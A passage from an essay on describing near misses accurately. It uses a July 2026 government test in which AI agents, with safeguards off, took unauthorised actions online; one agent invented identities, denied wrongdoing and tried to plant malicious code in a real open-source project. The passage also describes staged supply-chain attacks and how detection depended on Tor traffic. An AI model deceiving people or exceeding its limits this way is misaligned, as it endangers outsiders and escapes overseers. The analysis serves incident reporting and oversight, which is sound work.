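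"Ten times the risk" also leaves out what the risk was before. Suppose a reactor normally has a 1 in 50,000 chance of core damage each year, and a faulty valve multiplies the risk by ten for one week. If the fault lasted all year, the chance would be 1 in 5,000. In one week, the fault adds about 1 in 290,000 to the chance of core damage. That is enough to count as a precursor, but it is about 290 times below the threshold for a significant one. Most people who read that a reactor had a near miss would probably imagine worse odds.

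However, a small risk for one reactor can be a large one for an industry. If 100 such reactors ran with the faulty valve all year, they would average one case of core damage every 50 years instead of every 500. That would give a regulator good reason to have the valve fixed, and an advocate good reason to complain if it wasn't. "Near miss" is a poor label for the single week, but the group could still be right to worry about repeated faults.

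Core damage does not always harm the public, either. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. Someone who describes a faulty valve as "almost another Chernobyl" needs evidence about the containment as well as the core.

### Does crying wolf cost credibility?

The usual argument against exaggeration is that people stop listening. The best evidence comes from weather warnings and is mixed. The floodplain survey and the study of South Carolina's evacuations, both described earlier, found little sign of a cry-wolf effect.

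In a more worrying result, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Other differences between these places may explain part of the gap. But the study measured deaths, which matter more than what people say in surveys they would do.

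In a later survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, however, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were *more* likely to take shelter.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn avoids the problem of comparing places. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, after receiving advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, and a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

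A single exaggerated account probably damages credibility less than people who warn against crying wolf tend to assume, though a long run of them might do more damage. Weather is also an imperfect guide, because anyone can see that a tornado didn't come. Readers of an exaggerated near miss usually can't check for themselves, so unless someone publishes a correction, as happened with the drone, they may never learn that the danger was smaller than described.

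Specialists are more likely than other readers to notice an exaggeration. A naval officer who reads that a boarding nearly caused World War III may dismiss the whole story, including the part about unchecked AI output, and the officer's opinion may matter more than those of many other readers. Advocates of new verification rules need such people to take the problem seriously.

Exaggeration can also do harm without anyone losing trust. If every event is described as a near catastrophe, readers can't tell Davis-Besse from a faulty valve. They may also support the wrong remedy. Someone who thinks the ship episode was about a world war may want a hotline to Beijing, while someone who thinks it was about an unchecked report will want a person to verify the cargo. Both could be good ideas, but the published facts support verifying the cargo much more directly.

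### When understatement costs more

Advocates reasonably reply that playing an event down misleads people too. The Maritime Executive concluded that, because officials caught the error in time, the ship episode was "merely a misuse of resources". The magazine described the actual harm fairly well, but it judged a dangerous process by a result that depended on luck or safeguards, much as participants in the near-miss experiments judged a lucky manager. On another day, the same process might have put armed Americans on a Chinese ship.

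An undramatic account of a near miss can do great harm when the hazard is severe. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the plant that later had the corroded lid, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and someone closed off the leak after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged it to send clearer instructions to other plants, but the instructions did not go out in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island faced a stuck valve and made much the same mistake, and the reactor was damaged beyond repair. Investigators picked out this one case afterwards, so it doesn't show that most quiet near misses lead to accidents.

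One of the two errors is often much worse than the other. A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $10 billion disaster is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 10,000. With those figures, a warning would be well worth heeding even if it proved unnecessary 999 times in 1,000.

But this is a reason to act on small probabilities, not to describe them as large. In the invented example, boarding the ship had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war. If that war would have killed 100,000 people, the expected toll of each such boarding would be 100 lives. That is a strong case for checking AI-assisted intelligence before anyone sends a boarding team, and an advocate can make it without claiming that war was close.

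The harder objection is that readers ignore small probabilities, so a careful account may leave them as unconcerned as if they had read nothing. This will be true of some readers. In the road-salting experiment, people who saw the probabilities followed the advice more often, which is a little encouraging, but they were playing a game with clear penalties and had good reason to pay attention. Someone glancing at a headline about a ship has less reason to, and an honest writer may have to accept a smaller reaction than "World War III" would get.

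## How can a contained AI incident be described accurately?

An accurate description gives readers enough facts to judge how bad an incident was and how much worse it could have been. Tone matters less, because a writer can mislead readers in a calm or an alarming tone without writing anything false. A good example is a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

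### The July test

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where AI agents attempt hacking challenges. It tested seven models in 122 runs. The agents had live internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model offered malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

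The agent was trying to solve the challenge. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it wrongly believed that a machine inside the test would install the altered software. The project was unrelated to AISI.

### Two accounts that are both true

A writer could give these events a resilience framing:

> During a routine cybersecurity test, AISI detected unusual data transfers and stopped all related tests within an hour. Some AI agents had acted outside their task, and one had offered malicious code to a software project, whose maintainer refused it. No agent tried to break out of the secure test environment, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

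Or a vulnerability framing:

> For more than a day, an AI agent in a British government test tried to plant malicious code in software that real people use. It invented identities, contacted the people who run the project, and denied everything when a stranger exposed it. Human vigilance rather than a technical barrier kept the code out. Agents began acting without authorisation on 25 July, but AISI did not notice until the 28th.

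The resilience version leaves out the agent's deception and the three days before the alert. "Within an hour" is accurate, but the hour starts when AISI noticed. The sentence about the secure environment is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent with open internet access could reach the public without breaking out.

The vulnerability version leaves out that AISI had disabled safeguards and allowed internet access, that the agent took no such actions in 112 runs, and that AISI found no evidence of harm. It also leaves out that the agent may have thought the people it was deceiving were part of the exercise, though AISI says its evidence on this is mixed.

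Neither version mentions a small effect on an outsider. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), a suspicious user tested the malicious code, and the agent briefly had access to that user's sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky programs. This is consistent with "no evidence of real-world harm" but would contradict a claim of "no effect on anyone".

### Why 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products

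Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this doesn't mean that AI products misbehave 8% of the time, partly because the test conditions were unusual. Commercial users get these models with the filters on, and few ask for help with a hacking challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, though some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge.

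The 8% also depends on which models AISI happened to run most often.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 in all 122 runs and it had misbehaved at the same rate, there would have been misbehavior in about 26 runs instead of 10. Even the separate rates don't allow a fair comparison between models because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI hasn't established that it tested them under matching conditions.

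The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A standard calculation that assumes independent runs gives a 95% range of roughly 4% to 14%, but the real uncertainty is larger. Counting 19 actions instead of 10 runs would make this problem worse, since most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

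None of this shows that the rate in ordinary use is negligible. If agents carried out ten million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would still produce ten incidents daily. We can't determine from the July test whether the actual rate is one in a million, higher or lower. The test is more informative for evaluators planning a similar test with open internet access, who should expect that some agents may misuse that access.

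### What a full account contains

The gaps in the two short versions suggest what a full account needs.

| A full account states | Without it, readers may |
|---|---|
| What the system did | Imagine anything from a glitch to a rebellion |
| Under what conditions | Assume that the products they use behave the same way |
| What harm occurred | Confuse "no harm found" with "no effect on anyone" |
| What stopped it | Credit the wrong person or safeguard |
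| Whether that would work again | Mistake a lucky escape for a dependable defence |
| The averted outcome and its missing steps | Fill in the worst outcome they can think of |
| What is unknown | Treat early findings as final |
| What has changed since | Fear a gap that someone has closed, or trust a fix that nobody has tested |

The maintainer refused the code, but The Hacker News reports that a bystander publicly warned that it was malicious, and gives that person the main credit for stopping it. Open-source projects rely on people reading each other's code, so the refusal was partly a safeguard working as intended. But a small project may not have another expert watching, so this one was also partly lucky.

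The same defence probably would not work reliably again. A later study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), found that a newer model's simulated attacks included submitting harmless contributions before malicious ones. A maintainer who had already accepted several useful changes from an account might read the next one less carefully. AISI's detection may have depended on luck too. Traffic through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, triggered the alert, so an agent that used only an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

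The worst plausible outcome averted was the malicious code reaching the project's users. For that to happen, the maintainer would have had to accept the code, and people would have had to install the altered software before anyone noticed. The Hacker News writes that accepting the code would have compromised the computers of anyone developing the software and anyone who later downloaded its installer. That makes the later steps plausible, but it doesn't show that the maintainer was close to accepting the code. Outsiders caught three successive versions of it. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, by which it seems to mean that only human attention prevented success. By the step-by-step test in the previous section, "tried to" is well supported, but "almost" would need evidence that the maintainer was about to accept the code.

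Some changes since the incident may be for the worse. AISI promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that agents can solve each task as intended. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that by 1 October AISI had described extra layers of network isolation and acknowledged that no single layer was enough. But Souly and colleagues at AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks of this kind more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It still attempted them, though less often, when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Souly and colleagues simulated every tool the model used, and believe that its awareness of the simulation may have driven some of the behaviour.

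A full version for general readers could go like this:

> In July 2026, AISI tested how well seven AI models could hack a simulated network. It allowed internet access, switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent, responsible for most of them, spent more than a day trying to get malicious code into a real software project, using false identities to win approval. A member of the public warned that the code was malicious, and the project's maintainer refused it. The agent briefly had access to an isolated environment where an outsider was testing the code. AISI noticed the activity three days after it began and has found no evidence of real-world harm. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have infected the computers of people who installed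 the software, though there is no evidence that acceptance was close. Human review might miss a more careful attempt. Nobody knows how often agents would do this in ordinary use, or whether this agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI has since announced tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of its tests. In later simulations, a newer model attempted similar attacks more often than earlier ones from the same developer.

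The full version is more than three times as long as either short version, and it still omits details such as the faulty instructions in some runs, the agent's denials, and how quickly AISI stopped the tests once it noticed. But readers learn both how serious the behaviour was and what limited it, instead of mostly one or the other.

### Should a warning play down the good news?

Sandman advises safety professionals to describe near misses selectively. Because people tend to find near misses reassuring, he recommends stressing how close the accident came and how lucky everyone was, and playing down how well the safeguards worked or people responded. He also recommends convincing the audience beforehand, "if it's true", that the dangerous behaviour produces few near misses for each accident.

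That last condition is a problem for AI, because nobody knows how many incidents like the July test happen for each one that does serious damage. A communicator who stresses how close an incident came to causing such damage, without knowing this ratio, may encourage more alarm than the evidence justifies.

In *Five rules for evidence communication*, a comment article in *Nature*, Michael Blastland and colleagues (2020) argue that scientists should aim to inform people rather than persuade them. They recommend presenting evidence on all sides without false balance, disclosing uncertainty, stating how good the evidence is, and anticipating misunderstandings. On this view, a communicator who hides the maintainer's refusal so that readers stay worried is making a judgment that readers should make themselves.

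A persuasive account can sometimes win more support than a balanced one, but it may make the communicator less credible. John Kerr and colleagues (2022) gave British participants either a persuasive or a balanced message about nuclear power. Those who read the persuasive message supported nuclear power more but rated the information as less trustworthy. In a similar experiment on Covid-19 vaccines, the two messages produced similar levels of trust and intention to get vaccinated. An organisation that expects to report more incidents has good reason to care about losing credibility.

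Sandman is right that a bare account of a harmless outcome may already reassure people, as the experiments on lucky managers suggested, and "inform, don't persuade" can obscure this. If AISI had reported only that the maintainer refused the code, the report would have been true but would probably have left many readers too comfortable. To inform people, a communicator therefore has to volunteer the facts about vulnerability, including the three-day delay and the reliance on human attention.

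Playing down resilience is the part of the advice to reject. An account can reasonably stress a real weakness near the top, but if it plays down what stopped the attack, readers get a less accurate picture of the risk and lose the most useful clue about how to prevent the next attack.

### A threat and something to do about it

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, gives a practical reason for keeping that clue. Researchers distinguish the threat from *efficacy*, which covers whether a protective action works and whether the audience can take it. A common theory is that frightened people who see nothing useful to do try to control their fear, for example by denying the danger, instead of controlling the danger.

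Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. They worked better when they included information about efficacy, but there was no sign that they backfired without it. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour. They found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

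Both reviews found that pairing a threat with an effective action helps, but they differ on whether fear helps without one. The stricter review is better designed to answer that question, but few experiments met its conditions. Most of this research also concerns personal behaviour, especially health, so it provides little evidence about whether frightened readers would support a law on AI testing.

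The right response to the July test depends on the reader. Software maintainers can be wary of urgent requests from unfamiliar accounts, and of endorsements from other unfamiliar accounts. Evaluators can restrict internet access and watch tests as they run. AISI recommends that organisations in general follow standard security practices and take care when verifying outside code. Most other readers can't do much, and a writer shouldn't invent a task to reassure them. Claims that an action works need evidence, as claims about danger do.

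Someone read the code and refused it, which gives maintainers evidence that careful review can work. Sandman would class this as resilience and play it down. If the fear-appeal research applies here, playing it down would make the warning less effective with maintainers, who are best placed to act on it.

### What changes with the speaker

Developers and testers usually hold the only records, so they are responsible for reporting how many runs there were, which safeguards were off, when the first unauthorised action and the first alert occurred, and how any fix performed in testing. AISI did much of this well. It admitted that its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the tests as they ran and that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. Describing the episode as "a controlled evaluation" is harder to defend, because AISI itself reports that agents approached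 real strangers without its knowledge.

AISI wrote that the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated, while Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. As with Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the set-up explains how agents could reach outsiders but not why one of them deceived people for more than a day, so a developer's account should cover both the set-up and the deception.

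Journalists have less space and often have to rely on the developer's account. Moon (2026) describes the permissive test conditions, but the word "spree" in her headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, suggests many attacks by several systems, when one agent was responsible for most of them. Scientific American's headline, *AI agents went rogue again*, has a similar problem. Muncaster's (2026) headline, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, is more precise about the setting, though "unsanctioned behavior" is vague.

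A short report can cover the action, the conditions, the outcome and what stopped it, as this 36-word example does: "In a UK government test with some safeguards switched off, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. A member of the public raised the alarm, and the maintainer refused it." A journalist should add a sentence saying that nobody knows how often this happens outside tests. "No evidence of harm" should also be attributed to AISI until someone independent has checked. AISI has said that it intends to have METR do an outside review.

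Advocates can reasonably choose which incident to discuss and which weakness to put first, since readers know they are arguing for something. But the weakness should support the policy they are arguing for. Someone who wants a rule requiring live monitoring of risky tests can point to the three-day delay, which is well documented and relevant. The 8% figure would weaken the same argument, because an opponent could easily show that it doesn't measure what it appears to.

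### A US definition of losing control

Even careful accounts are hard to compare if every organisation counts different things. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies that deal with technical standards (NIST), intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) offered a common definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document refers to the most advanced AI as "super intelligence", or SI. It defines an *SI control incident* as an occurrence in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set on the task or on human oversight.

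The July test fits this classification. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but that limit was at least implicit. The classification doesn't depend on whether anyone outside was harmed, which would help when comparing incidents because people often disagree about harm for weeks.

The agencies also define an *SI control near-miss* as an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. This differs from a disaster narrowly avoided, which is also called a near miss. The malicious code may have been a near miss for the software's users, but under the US definition it was a control incident, because the agent had already exceeded its limits. If an AISI filter had blocked the agent's first attempt to contact a stranger, the result might have been a control near-miss instead. A journalist who reads that a developer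 had "three near-misses" therefore needs to ask whether the developer nearly lost control of an agent or nearly caused a disaster.

The word "uninstructed" is also hard to apply. In prompt injection, an outsider plants hidden instructions that an agent obeys. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed and not as the primary cause of a control incident. In the July test, later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them. It is unclear whether the later agents were uninstructed or were following an adversary, in this case another AI, so investigators could reach different counts from the same logs.

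Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims exposed. This criticism seems right about the definition, which starts from the operator's limits rather than what happened to outsiders, but it is less fair to the practices as a whole. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want operators to set up channels for reports from affected third parties and to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised.

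Several of the ten practices would produce facts that a full account needs. As National Law Review summarises them, operators should keep time-stamped logs, including records of actions that a safeguard rejected, and have people verify the key facts. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If a replay confirmed it, AISI could write "the new monitoring flags this attack at its first step" instead of "we have added monitoring". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

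All of this is voluntary, and the agencies left severity scores to future work. Until those scores exist, "control incident" could describe both an agent sending an unwanted email and the breach of Hugging Face.

### What near-miss reporting could add

Near-miss reporting schemes collect accounts of events that did no harm, so that organisations can learn from them before an accident. The best known is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, pilots and others trust it partly because NASA runs it instead of the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone.

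The proposed arrangement for AI is similar. After meeting any legal duties, operators would voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with centres at NIST and the NSA, neither of which regulates AI developers. But copying the aviation model doesn't guarantee success. NASA also runs a scheme for American railways, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so they may behave more like the railways. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists incentives for disclosure and inconsistent definitions among the unsolved problems.

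Mandatory reporting can fill some gaps but depends on precise wording. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes US states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the key. "Significant" and "uninstructed" could become similar loopholes if a law adopted the October definition unchanged. A developer that didn't want to report an incident might decide that the agent's actions weren't significant, or that a stray web page had instructed it.

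A shared format would leave writers less freedom in how they describe an incident. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 recommended common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing as an area for future work. Eurasia Review published a more specific proposal for a short record of each incident, covering the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond them, the evidence, how people detected and contained the incident, the effects on outsiders, and the conditions for restarting. The record would also separate what the agent did from researchers' theories about what it intended.

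That covers most of a full account, but it would help to add the averted outcome, including the steps still needed to reach it, and the number of comparable runs without an incident. Voluntary reports in aviation can't provide a rate, but testers of AI agents usually know how many runs they started. If several of them published that number, along with the models, instructions and safeguards used, readers could compare 10 in 122 with other results.
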